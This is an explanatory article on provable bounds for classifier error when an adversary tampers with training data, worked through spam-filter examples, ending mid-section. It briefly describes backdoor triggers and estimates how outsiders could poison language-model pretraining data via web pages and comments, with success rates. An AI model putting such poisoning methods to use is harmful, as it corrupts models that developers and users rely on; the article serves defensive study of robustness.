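# Resilience bounds for classifiers: guarantees on test risk when training data are tampered with

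## What the guarantee says: data, tampering budget and risk

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as mail into spam and not spam. A learning algorithm, or learner, builds the rule from training examples labeled with the correct class. The usual theory assumes that these examples come from the same source as the cases the classifier will later sort. In data poisoning, someone breaks this assumption by altering part of the training data to make the classifier worse. A resilience bound is a proven upper limit on the classifier's error under any alteration of up to a stated number of examples.

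Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, traces the problem to 1985, when Leslie Valiant proposed a variant of his model of learning from examples in which some of the examples are malicious. Valiant had published the original model, which became the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, a year earlier.

### A spam filter and its risk

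Suppose a mail provider collects n = 1,000 messages and its staff label each one as spam or not spam. The provider represents each message by its counts of 50 chosen words. The spam filter is a linear classifier, which means it multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total passes a threshold.

Spammers attack filters through their training data. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts by spammer groups to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The groups reported large amounts of spam as not spam.

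Write x for the numbers that describe a message, y for its correct label, h for a filter, and D for the probability distribution of all the mail the provider's customers receive. The risk of h is the probability that it errs on a fresh message:

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

The provider cannot compute this number, because it never sees all the mail. What it can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on a given set S of examples:

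$$\hat R_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so a filter that gets 30 of the 1,000 messages wrong has an empirical risk of 3%. Finding the linear filter with the fewest errors is computationally hard, so most practical methods minimise a surrogate loss that is easier to work with. One example is the hinge loss used in support vector machines, which also penalises correct predictions that are too close to the decision boundary. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical risk from a fixed class.

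A classifier with low empirical risk can still have high risk. For example, a filter that memorises the 1,000 messages makes no errors on them but is useless on new ones. This is overfitting, and the danger grows with the richness of the class. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider the class of filters that flag a message when it has more than t exclamation marks. Any single message can get either label, depending on t, but with two messages, no t flags the one with fewer marks and spares the other, so d = 1. For linear classifiers on m numbers, Servedio gives d = m + 1, which makes 51 for the provider's filter. As n grows, the gap between risk and empirical risk shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) for every classifier in the class at once.

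Theorists call the setting realisable when they assume that some linear filter sorts all mail perfectly, and agnostic when they do not assume this. Real mail fits the agnostic setting, since people disagree about what counts as spam.

### The tampering game

Now let an outsider tamper with 20 of the 1,000 messages. The order of events matters a good deal, and *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, a 2017 paper on the strongest common version of the problem, sets it out much like this:

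1. The provider draws a clean sample S of n examples, independently, from D.
2. The adversary reads all of S. They also know D and the learning algorithm.
3. The adversary changes at most k examples, whichever they like. The result is the received sample S′.
4. The learner trains on S′, without knowing which examples changed, and outputs a classifier A(S′).
5. Fresh, untampered examples from D determine the risk of A(S′).

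The number k is the tampering budget, and η = k/n is the tampering rate: here 20 messages, or 2%.

Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced this adversary in 2002 under the name nasty noise. In their version, the number of corrupted examples is random and follows a binomial distribution, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains. At a rate of 2%, that means 20 messages on average, with a standard deviation between four and five. A fixed budget is simpler to reason about and loses little, because a guarantee for 35 changes covers nearly every outcome of the random count.

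Valiant's older model, malicious noise, gives the adversary less power because a coin toss decides which examples they may corrupt. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 messages come from a newly opened bank. Under nasty noise, the adversary can remove exactly those 20, so the filter has no examples of the bank's mail to learn from. Under malicious noise at the same rate, they can usually corrupt at most one of the 20.

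*Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) assumes an adversary who can read all the data and has unlimited computing power. It justifies the read access with the example of a hospital whose data center collects readings from many devices. An intruder there may be able to read all the records but alter only those from a few vulnerable devices. There is also a mathematical reason to assume a strong adversary, since a bound that holds against one who knows everything also holds against one who knows less.

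### What counts as a change

Guarantees differ in the kinds of change they allow. In the table, (x, y) is an example in the clean sample, and the adversary may apply the change described to up to k examples.

| Change | What the adversary does | Size of the received sample |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | swaps (x, y) for any pair (x′, y′) | n |
| Inserting | adds any pair (x′, y′) | up to n + k |
| Deleting | removes (x, y) | at least n − k |
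| Flipping a label | keeps x and changes y to the other label | n |
| Altering features within a limit | keeps y and moves x to some x′ no further away than ε | n |
| Altering features without limit | keeps y and changes x to any x′ | n |

Flipping a label is a special case of replacing an example. An adversary who turns (x, spam) into (x, not spam) has replaced one pair with another that has the same x. Any guarantee against 20 replacements therefore covers 20 flipped labels. The converse is false, because a guarantee against flips assumes that the text of every message is genuine. Both kinds of feature change are also special cases of replacement. Insertions and deletions change the size of the sample, so comparing them with replacements requires converting the budgets.

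Park and colleagues point out a less obvious way to do the same damage. Their adversary can alter features without limit, so it can replace the text of a message labelled "spam" with an ordinary invoice. The sample then contains an invoice labelled as spam, even though the adversary changed no labels.

A tight enough limit on feature changes closes this route. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe limited tampering by two numbers, one for how far each feature may move and one for how far the label may. Only label flips are possible when the feature limit is zero, and only clean-label attacks when the label limit is zero. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, rates clean-label attacks as stealthier because each altered example still agrees with its label and passes inspection.

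### The worst case as a formula

Write T_k(S) for the set of all samples that the adversary can make from S with at most k changes of the permitted kind. The worst-case risk of a learner A on the clean sample S is

$$R_k(A, S) = \max_{S' \in T_k(S)} R(A(S'))$$

This depends on the luck of the draw, since S may be unrepresentative before anyone tampers with it. A resilience bound B therefore comes with a small failure probability δ. For every distribution D,

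$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\big[\, R(A(S')) \le B \ \text{ for every } S' \in T_k(S) \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

For the spam filter with δ = 0.05, the guarantee means that whatever mail the customers receive, in at least 95% of draws of 1,000 clean messages, no way of changing 20 of them leads the learner to a filter with risk above B. This bound may depend on n, k, the richness of the class and, in the agnostic setting, the risk of the best classifier in the class. Plain ERM already has a bound of this form.

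The words "for every S′" come inside the brackets, after the draw of S, because the adversary sees the sample before tampering with it. An adversary who had to commit to a plan before the draw would be weaker. According to *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022), that weaker case amounts to drawing the training data from a distribution that differs from the true one by at most η in the probability of any event.

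The fresh message is drawn after the adversary tampers with the training data, so the adversary must use a single tampered training set to cause errors across all future mail. An adversary who already knows which message they want misclassified faces a different problem, because they can tailor the tampering to that message. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) stresses that the training data are then no longer independent of the test case.

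Risk is an average, so a bound on it doesn't limit where the errors fall. If B is 5% and the new bank sends 2% of all mail, a filter that loses every message from the bank may still satisfy the bound. Park and colleagues address one version of this problem by measuring the error separately on positive and negative examples and taking the larger rate. They also take the maximum over all clean samples and all tamperings, making no exception for unlucky samples, and call an algorithm g-resilient if the result never exceeds g. A value of 1 means that the adversary can make the classifier get every positive example wrong, or every negative one. However, their measure counts errors on the clean training sample. Extending the guarantee to new mail also requires bounding the gap between error on the sample and error on the distribution, which depends on the VC dimension.

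### Random errors, disguised messages and triggers

Three other problems look similar, and a resilience bound solves none of the last two.

Suppose first that the provider's staff are careless and have a 2% chance of mislabeling each message. With enough data, the learner can average out these errors. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed that certain simple rules remain learnable when random noise flips labels at any rate below one half, though learning becomes harder as the rate approaches one half, as Servedio reports. Such a theorem relies on the errors being random, so it gives no protection against someone who reads the sample and picks the 20 most influential labels to change.

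A spammer can also disguise the message without tampering with the training data. Bursztein describes a spammer who discovered that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable domain names, hoping to get past the filter. Resilience bounds do not apply to this attack because they assume that the test messages come from D.

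Backdoor attacks combine the two. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an attacker who plants training examples that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label, so that the classifier later errs whenever the same trigger appears. In the spam example, the trigger could be an odd phrase that ordinary mail almost never contains. The backdoor then barely changes the filter's risk, so a filter with a working backdoor can comfortably satisfy a resilience bound.

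### Proof and track record

Many defences against poisoning are supported only by experiments in which the classifier withstood known attacks. Each attack tests one S′, so it gives only a lower limit on the worst-case risk. If the most damaging of ten attacks pushes the filter's risk to 4%, the worst case is at least 4%, but it could be 40%. Testing every possible S′ is infeasible, because there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways just to choose which 20 of 1,000 messages to tamper with. Sosnin and colleagues observe that traditional defences often target a particular attack or model and may fail against new attacks. A guarantee requires a proof of an upper limit on the worst-case risk.

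Some proofs cover a learning algorithm in general and give a bound before anyone has collected data. Others produce a certificate, a proved statement computed for a given data set or model, that no tampering within the budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. A certificate is sound if the stated harm is never less than the true worst case, and exact if it equals the worst case. Suppose the best possible attack makes the filter misclassify 70 of 1,000 test messages. A certificate of "at most 120" is sound, "at most 70" is sound and exact, and "at most 50" is false. "At most 1,000" is also sound, but it is useless because there are only 1,000 test messages.

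Exact certificates require a lot of computation. Sosnin and colleagues, who call exact certificates "complete", obtain them by writing the tampering, the training and the test as one large optimisation problem, and so far they have done this for small linear models. Their certificates hold only for one fixed starting point and one fixed order of the training data.

### Where the budget comes from

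The tampering budget k is an assumption about who can reach the data, and we cannot derive it by proof. A bound for k = 20 no longer applies if an attacker changes more than 20 messages.

There is plenty of evidence that outsiders can get text into the training data of language models, whose developers gather text from the open web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl, a public web archive used in many training sets. In January 2023 the Russian outlet RT published a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When the researchers gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence, it completed the article almost word for word. In the terms of the table this is insertion, and it required only publishing a web page. However, archived pages may not end up in the training data. The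 researchers could recover nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that someone who owns no website could poison pretraining data by posting comments. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. In simulations on archived pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or one in 770 attempts. Poisoning 20 pages would therefore take about 15,000 attempts, and Graf and colleagues consider even several hundred thousand feasible with automated commenting.

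## Why minimising training error already gives a bound

Once the mail provider has chosen a tampering budget, it can get a resilience bound just by picking the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the received sample. This is ERM with the 0-1 loss. The proof uses a counting argument and one standard sampling theorem.

Suppose the provider now has n = 10,000 labelled messages and chooses among 1,000 candidate rules, each of which flags a message if it contains one particular word. The adversary may change k = 100 messages, a tampering rate of 1%.

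### The argument line by line

Take any rule h and count its errors on the clean sample S and on the received sample S′. The samples differ in at most k places, and each of those places adds or removes at most one error. Therefore

$$|\hat R_{S'}(h) - \hat R_S(h)| \le \frac{k}{n}$$

A rule that misclassifies 1,000 of the clean messages misclassifies between 900 and 1,100 of the received ones, whether the adversary changed labels, texts or both.

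Now write ĥ for the rule that ERM picks from the received sample, and h* for the rule in the class with the lowest risk. The adversary can make ĥ look up to k errors better than it is, and h* up to k errors worse:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat R_S(\hat h) &\le \hat R_{S'}(\hat h) + \tfrac{k}{n} && \text{(at most } k \text{ examples differ)}\\
&\le \hat R_{S'}(h^*) + \tfrac{k}{n} && \text{(} \hat h \text{ has the fewest errors on } S'\text{)}\\
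&\le \hat R_S(h^*) + \tfrac{2k}{n} && \text{(at most } k \text{ examples differ)}
\end{aligned}$$

So on the clean messages, which the provider never gets to see, ĥ makes at most 200 more errors than h*.

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For Self-Supervised Learning, Rationality Implies Generalization, Provably*, state this step as a lemma about label noise. They randomise each label with probability η and measure training accuracy against the original labels. ERM's accuracy then falls by at most 2η on average. They call the result "arguably folklore" and prove it in the same way, going from the clean labels to the noisy ones and back. The proof uses randomness only to calculate the average number of wrong labels, so it also covers an adversary who picks the labels.

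What remains is the step from the sample to all future mail. Let Δ be the largest gap between risk and clean empirical risk over the whole class H:

$$\Delta = \max_{h \in H} |R(h) - \hat R_S(h)|$$

Using this gap once for ĥ and once for h* gives

$$R(\hat h) \le \hat R_S(\hat h) + \Delta \le \hat R_S(h^*) + \frac{2k}{n} + \Delta \le R(h^*) + \frac{2k}{n} + 2\Delta$$

We call this the advance bound because the provider can state it before training. It holds even if no rule in the class is perfect.

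The size of Δ comes from the sampling theorem. Goel (2025), in *Application*, a set of lecture notes, proves that for a finite class and the 0-1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof starts with a single rule fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the rule's empirical risk differs from its risk by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Adding up this bound over all |H| rules, setting the total equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula.

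With 1,000 rules, 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, Δ is at most about 0.023. The advance bound therefore adds 0.02 for tampering and 0.046 for sampling, or 0.066 in total. If the best single-word rule errs on 10% of the mail, ERM returns a rule that errs on at most 16.6%, whatever the adversary does with their 100 messages.

A larger class needs relatively little extra training data, because Δ depends on the class's size only through its logarithm. In Goel's spam filter example, 2,440 messages bring Δ down to 0.05 for 5,000 single-word rules, and 4,000 messages do the same for 12.5 million two-word rules.

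Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that for infinite classes, such as the linear filters, a term based on the VC dimension replaces the logarithm. For the 50-word filter trained on 1,000 messages, √(d/n) is about 0.23. The 20 tampered messages add four percentage points to the bound, so sampling error contributes far more.

### Why it does not help the adversary to see the data

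Minimising training error gives a bound on test risk even though the adversary reads S before choosing what to change, which makes ĥ depend on S in a way the provider cannot control.

Tampering would ruin a guarantee about one fixed rule. But *Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Dekel and Andrew, 2011) explains that ordinary learning has the same difficulty without any adversary. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a rule after looking at the data, so the empirical risk of that rule is a biased estimate of its risk. Proving a bound that holds for all the rules at once solves this, because the bound then covers whichever rule the learner picks.

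The same remedy works against the adversary because Δ depends only on the clean sample and the class, both of which are fixed before the tampering starts. With probability at least 95% over the draw of S, the advance bound holds for every possible S′ simultaneously, as a resilience bound must.

For one rule fixed in advance, the same calculation gives a gap of at most 0.014. Covering all 1,000 rules raises this bound to 0.023, which the provider has to accept whether or not anyone tampers with the data.

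The adversary's knowledge makes a common way of testing classifiers unreliable. Practitioners often train several classifiers on part of the data and test them on the rest. The smaller, single-rule gap normally applies to each classifier because the classifiers are independent of the held-out set. Under nasty noise, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, they need not be. An adversary who has read both parts can tamper with the training part so that it yields a classifier that happens to do well on the held-out part. The provider can avoid this by testing on fresh messages the adversary has neither seen nor altered.

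### A bound to read off after training

The advance bound contains R(h*), which nobody knows. The same ingredients give another bound without it. For every rule h in the class,

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \Delta \le \hat R_{S'}(h) + \frac{k}{n} + \Delta$$

We call this the after-training bound. Once the provider assumes a budget, it can compute every term on the right-hand side from the tampered data. In the example, the bound adds 0.01 + 0.023 = 0.033 to the training error, so a rule that gets 9% of the received messages wrong has a risk of at most 12.3%.

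This derivation does not use ERM, so the after-training bound holds for any rule in the class, including one that the provider trained with another method, picked by hand or even accepted from the adversary.

The two bounds suit different decisions. Before collecting any data, the provider can use the advance bound to decide how many messages it needs, or how much tampering it can tolerate. Afterwards it has an actual filter and wants a number for that filter. For ERM, the after-training bound is never the worse of the two, because

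$$\hat R_{S'}(\hat h) \le \hat R_{S'}(h^*) \le R(h^*) + \Delta + \frac{k}{n}$$

If the best rule has a risk of 10%, ERM's rule misclassifies at most 13.3% of the received sample, and adding 3.3 points gives the bound of 16.6% again. If ERM's rule makes fewer errors on the sample, the bound falls by the same amount.

The adversary can still influence the computed number. They can plant messages that a good rule misclassifies, which makes the provider's guarantee weaker than it needs to be. They can also plant messages that make a bad rule look more accurate than it is, but the k/n term already allows for that.

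### The factor of two is real

An adversary can nearly reach the 2k/n term, so a tighter proof could not reduce it much. Suppose that two of the candidate words appear in exactly the same messages, except that a new bank's mail contains only the second word. The rule based on the first word is always right, and the rule based on the second word errs only by flagging the bank's mail.

Of the 10,000 clean messages, 199 come from the bank. The adversary relabels 100 of these as spam. On the received sample, the correct rule now makes 100 errors and its rival makes 99, so ERM picks the rival. On the clean sample, the rival misclassifies all 199 of the bank's messages, one short of the limit of 200 errors.

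Diochnos gives a general version of this attack. Each input is a list of yes/no features, all lists are equally likely, and the rules depend only on the number of yes answers. ERM groups inputs by that number and gives each group its majority label. The adversary selects groups with a total probability just above ε and flips slightly more than half of the labels in each. With enough data, a budget just above ε/2 forces ERM to a risk of at least ε. Since the attack only flips labels, the factor of two would remain even if every text were guaranteed to be genuine.

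*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) proved that any class of finite VC dimension can be learned to any error above 2η, given enough examples. No learning method that outputs a deterministic classifier can improve on this, but *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) reports that randomised classifiers can.

Getting close to 2η takes a lot of data. Suppose the tampering rate stays at 1% and some rule in the class is perfect. The advance bound then guarantees a risk of at most 5% with about 24,000 messages, but guaranteeing 2.5% takes about 850,000. More data helps much more when the adversary can change only a fixed number of messages. If that number is 100, tampering adds 0.02 percentage points to the bound for a provider with a million messages.

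In some results, the error given for ERM is η, half the figure here. Blanc attributes the difference to how error is measured. Suppose an adversary changes the labels on a share η of all mail and the provider samples from the altered version. The true rule disagrees with the altered labels on a share η of messages, so ERM can find a rule that does about as well against those labels. But that rule may disagree with them on messages the adversary left alone, so its error against the true labels can reach 2η.

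### Random selection makes the problem much easier

ERM does far better when chance selects the examples, which Diochnos calls noise as opposed to poisoning. If careless staff mislabel each message with the same probability η < 1/2, a rule with risk R(h) disagrees with a noisy label with probability

$$\eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,R(h)$$

This increases with R(h), so the noise squeezes the rules closer together without changing their order. With enough data, ERM still finds a rule that is nearly as good as the best. If the class contains a perfect rule, Diochnos shows that the following number of examples brings the risk below ε:

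$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}$$

For 1,000 rules, ε = 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 8,800 messages at a noise rate of 1% and about 212,000 at 40%. If an adversary could choose 40% of the messages, the advance bound would be useless, because its 2k/n term alone would be 80%.

The result also holds, with the same sample size, in a partly malicious version where chance selects labels and an adversary decides whether to flip each selected one. Diochnos credits this to Sloan. If the adversary flips every selected label, the perfect rule makes fewer training errors than every bad rule, as in the random case. If the adversary then restores some labels, each restored label removes one error from the perfect rule's count and changes a bad rule's count by at most one, so the perfect rule still makes fewer errors.

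The damage comes mainly from the adversary's choice of which labels to flip. With a million messages and a perfect rule in the class, ERM's risk stays below 0.47% if the flipped labels are chosen at random, but is only guaranteed to stay below 2.46% if the adversary chooses them. The attack on the bank's mail shows that the actual risk can reach most of that 2.46%.

Experiments by Bansal and colleagues are consistent with this. They randomised 5% of the labels for 22 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Training accuracy fell by 0.07 to 2.08 percentage points, while their lemma about ERM allows a fall of up to ten. The comparison is loose because they fitted these classifiers by least squares instead of minimising the number of errors. The experiments also didn't test labels chosen by an adversary.

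### When the learner cannot find the minimum

With 1,000 rules, the provider can count the errors of each one. This is impractical for richer classes. For example, there are about 10¹⁵ rules that flag a message if it contains all the words on a list drawn from 50 words. Diochnos shows that finding the rule with the fewest errors in such a class is NP-hard in general, because a fast method would also solve vertex cover, a classic hard problem about networks.

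If a learner stops early with a rule whose received empirical risk is within γ of the minimum, the advance bound grows by γ. The after-training bound doesn't change, because it doesn't require the learner to have found the minimum.

However, γ can be large. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a label that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among some hidden subset of features is odd or even. A computer can find the subset quickly from clean data by solving linear equations. Once a small share of the labels is wrong, the best rule still exists and the advance bound still holds for ERM, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a rule that beats guessing. Diochnos calls this a central open problem, and cryptographers rely on it being hard.

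### When one example can count for any amount

The first step of the argument relied on each example's loss being between 0 and 1. If the loss can go up to B, the tampering term becomes 2Bk/n, and Δ also grows by a factor of B.

The hinge loss has no upper limit. Suppose that a linear filter gives some word a weight of 1, and the adversary plants a message labelled "not spam" that contains the word a million times. The hinge loss on that message is about a million, so it raises the filter's empirical loss over 10,000 messages by about 100, enough to overturn any ranking of the candidate filters. The 2k/n argument then gives no bound, even for k = 1. Park and colleagues prove that linear classifiers with convex losses, including support vector machines, fall short of the best resilience a linear classifier can have.

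The provider can still train a support vector machine as its filter and apply the after-training bound. It only has to count the filter's 0-1 errors on the received sample and use the Δ for linear classifiers. If poisoning has made the filter bad at sorting real mail, the filter will also make many errors on the received sample, because at least 9,900 of the sample's 10,000 messages are genuine.

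### When the class can fit anything

Large neural networks can often fit every example in the training set, including the tampered ones. Fitting them all reduces the tampering term. A classifier with no errors on S′ can misclassify only the k changed examples in S, so its clean empirical risk is at most k/n above the best, instead of 2k/n. Bansal and colleagues make the same observation for label noise.

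The after-training bound is loose because Δ has to be large. In a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a network reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86% test accuracy. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones, the network again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. A Δ that holds for every distribution has to cover random labels too, so it must be about 0.9 for this kind of network. The bound is then at least 90% in both cases, which is true but not useful, because the network trained on the true labels has a test error of only 14%.

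*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* notes that, if computing time doesn't matter, a class can be learned to an error proportional to η under nasty noise if and only if its VC dimension is finite. In practice, a finite VC dimension doesn't help if it is far larger than n.

One way around this is to use a large network only to turn each input into a list of numbers, and then fit a linear classifier to those numbers. Bansal and colleagues tested systems that learn to produce the numbers without labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the linear classifiers reached only 15% to 25% training accuracy.

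They use a contrived example to show that this alone does not make Δ small. A network could produce useful numbers for every input in the training set and zeros for all others. The linear classifier on top might be unable to fit random labels and could still have excellent training accuracy, but on new inputs it would do no better than guessing. In effect, the class of classifiers depends on the training data, so an adversary who can alter inputs can influence it.

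The 1,000 word rules have the same weakness if the provider takes the most frequent words in the received sample as its candidates. The provider can fix this by using a dictionary of 5,000 words chosen beforehand, which raises Δ only from 0.023 to 0.025. Likewise, if the network learned its list of m numbers from separate data that the adversary could not tamper with, the class is the linear classifiers on m numbers. Both bounds are then useful again when n is well above m.

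## How the loss function changes the bound: linear classifiers compared

The 2k/n bound limits the overall error. Park and colleagues use a stricter measure, the higher of the two classes' error rates, to compare linear classifiers trained with different losses. A single altered example can ruin a classifier trained with a convex loss such as the hinge loss, while ERM with the 0-1 loss tolerates far more tampering. An extra condition on ERM raises the tolerance further, but only if the adversary's tampering is limited separately in at least one class, not just in total.

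### A separate budget for each class

Suppose the clean sample contains N⁺ positive and N⁻ negative examples. The adversary may change the features of up to α⁺ positive and α⁻ negative examples to any values they like, but the labels stay as they are. The learner trains on the received sample. Its classifier then gets e⁺ of the clean positive examples and e⁻ of the clean negative examples wrong. The resilience metric is the worse of the two error rates in the worst case:

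$$V = \max_{S,\,S'}\ \max\left(\frac{e^+}{N^+},\ \frac{e^-}{N^-}\right)$$

The outer maximum covers every clean sample S that some linear classifier classifies perfectly, and every received sample S′ within the two budgets. If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, V is the value for the most harmful one. An algorithm is g-resilient if V is at most g, where g may depend on the class sizes and the budgets. Park and colleagues call an algorithm perfectly attackable if V = 1.

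Suppose the mail provider has 75 spam messages (positive) and 25 genuine ones (negative). Its filter uses only one feature, the number of times the word "invoice" appears. Every spam message contains the word once and every genuine message contains it twice, so a filter that flags messages with at most one "invoice" classifies every message correctly.

A filter that flags all 100 of these messages has an overall error of 25%, but its worst-class error is 100% because it misclassifies all 25 genuine messages.

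### One altered message defeats any convex loss

Let x be the number of times the word appears. The linear score 3 − 2x gives every spam message +1 and every genuine message −1, so the hinge loss is zero on all 100 messages. The adversary then repeats the word in one spam message until it appears 1,000 times. That message now has a score of −1,997 and a hinge loss of 1,998. A filter that flags everything by giving every message a score of +1 has a loss of only 2 on each genuine message, or 50 in total.

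The learner could reduce the loss on the altered message by shrinking the weights. If it divides the score by s, the total loss becomes

$$99\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right) + 1 + \frac{1997}{s} = 100 + \frac{1898}{s}$$

for any s of at least 1. This never falls to 100, let alone 50. In fact, every linear filter that sorts the clean messages correctly has a loss above 100. The lowest possible loss is 50, so the learner flags everything.

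Park and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any convex loss, including the logistic loss, if the adversary can alter one example of either class. The graph of a convex loss never flattens out as predictions get worse, so one example far enough away can outweigh all the others. Their proof overlooks shrinking the weights, but the result still holds. A correct classifier, however small its weights, has a higher loss than one that scores every example zero, and a slight tilt towards the distant example brings the loss below that level.

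### When the hinge loss does hold up

The attack relies on an extreme feature value. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proves that the hinge loss can withstand tampering under three conditions:

- Every example, tampered or not, is a vector of length at most 1.
- A gap of width about γ, called the margin, separates the clean classes.
- In whatever direction we measure, nearly every new case has at least a share ρ of the clean examples close to it.

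The proof uses the gradient of the loss, which shows how each example pushes the weights. At the minimum, these pushes balance. A tampered example pushes with a strength of at most 1, because its length is at most 1. If the classifier got a typical new case wrong, the clean examples close to that case would each push towards the correct classifier with a strength of at least γ. At a tampering rate of η, the tampered examples cannot balance this push if

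$$(1-\eta)\,\rho\,\gamma > 2\eta$$

With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the hinge loss tolerates a tampering rate of about 2.4%. The risk can then be well below the tampering rate, because it depends only on how many cases lack close neighbours.

An adversary who can only flip labels does less harm, because the mislabelled examples affect the classifier in many different directions and their effects partly cancel. Talwar shows that, with m features, the hinge loss tolerates a constant share of flipped labels even if the margin is only a constant multiple of 1/√m. This result assumes that the examples of each class follow a smooth, bell-like distribution or a mixture of a few such distributions.

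Talwar cites a proof by Long and Servedio that, if the only assumption is a margin γ, methods based on convex losses tolerate only a tampering rate proportional to εγ, where ε is the error the learner aims for. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) describes another example by Long and Servedio, in which randomly flipping labels is enough to make linear classifiers trained with any of a wide family of convex losses no better than guessing, although ERM with the 0-1 loss withstands such noise.

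Giving suspicious examples less weight helps in theory. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, proves that a reweighted hinge loss tolerates a fixed tampering rate, however small the target error. The proof requires assumptions similar to Talwar's. The tolerated rate is 1/2³², about one example in 4.3 billion, but Shen made little effort to improve it.

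How much damage an attack does also depends on the data. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that, when classes follow normal distributions, linear learners can resist poisoning if the classes are far apart and vary little, and if the adversary can place examples only in a small region. This largely explains why the best attacks do great harm on some benchmark data sets and little on others. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) computes limits on the damage to logistic regression for particular data sets, although gaps remain between these limits and the strongest attacks found.

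### Where plain 0-1 minimisation breaks

With the 0-1 loss, the message with 1,000 copies of "invoice" counts as one error, like any other misclassified message, so the adversary has to alter many messages.

Suppose spammers can alter 25 spam messages and no genuine ones, so α = (25, 0). This is a natural assumption, because spammers write the spam. They make the word appear three times in each of the 25 messages. The perfect filter now makes 25 errors on the received sample. A filter that flags everything also makes 25, because it misclassifies the genuine messages. ERM may choose either one, so V = 1.

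Park and colleagues prove that ERM with the 0-1 loss is perfectly attackable if any of these conditions holds:

- α⁺ ≥ N⁺/2
- α⁻ ≥ N⁻/2
- α⁺ + α⁻ ≥ N⁻
- α⁺ + α⁻ ≥ N⁺

They do not prove that ERM is safe otherwise. The counting argument behind the 2k/n bound fills in part of the answer. The perfect classifier makes at most α⁺ + α⁻ errors on the received sample, so ERM's choice makes no more than that. Even if all its errors are on positive examples, it gets at most α⁺ + α⁻ of the received positive examples wrong. It may also be wrong about the α⁺ clean positive examples that the adversary replaced. The same reasoning applies to the negative class, and so

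$$e^+ \le 2\alpha^+ + \alpha^-, \qquad e^- \le \alpha^+ + 2\alpha^-$$

ERM therefore cannot lose a whole class if 2α⁺ + α⁻ < N⁺ and α⁺ + 2α⁻ < N⁻.

This leaves a gap at budgets such as (10, 8), where none of the four failure conditions holds but α⁺ + 2α⁻ = 26 is more than the 25 genuine messages. ERM can fail here too. The adversary removes "invoice" from eight genuine messages and makes it appear three times in each of ten spam messages. The received sample then contains 8 genuine messages without the word, 65 spam messages with it once, 17 genuine messages with it twice and 10 spam messages with it three times.

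| Filter | Errors on the received sample | Errors on the clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| Flags messages with at most one "invoice" | 18 | 0 |
| Flags messages with at least one "invoice" | 17 | 25, all the genuine mail |
| Flags everything | 25 | 25, all the genuine mail |
| Flags nothing | 75 | 75, all the spam |

ERM picks the filter with 17 errors and loses all the genuine mail.

The same attack works in general. The perfect filter is wrong about all α⁺ + α⁻ altered messages, while its rival is wrong only about the N⁻ − α⁻ genuine messages that the adversary left alone. The rival therefore makes no more errors than the perfect filter whenever α⁺ + 2α⁻ ≥ N⁻. Swapping the roles of the classes gives the condition 2α⁺ + α⁻ ≥ N⁺. These two conditions are the exact opposite of the safe ones, so no gap remains between them. They also include all four conditions of Park and colleagues.

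### Requiring a majority of each class

A filter that flags everything misclassifies every genuine message in the received sample. Park and colleagues rule out such filters with a majority constraint, which requires a classifier to get more than half of each received class right. Their learner picks the classifier with the fewest errors among those that meet this constraint.

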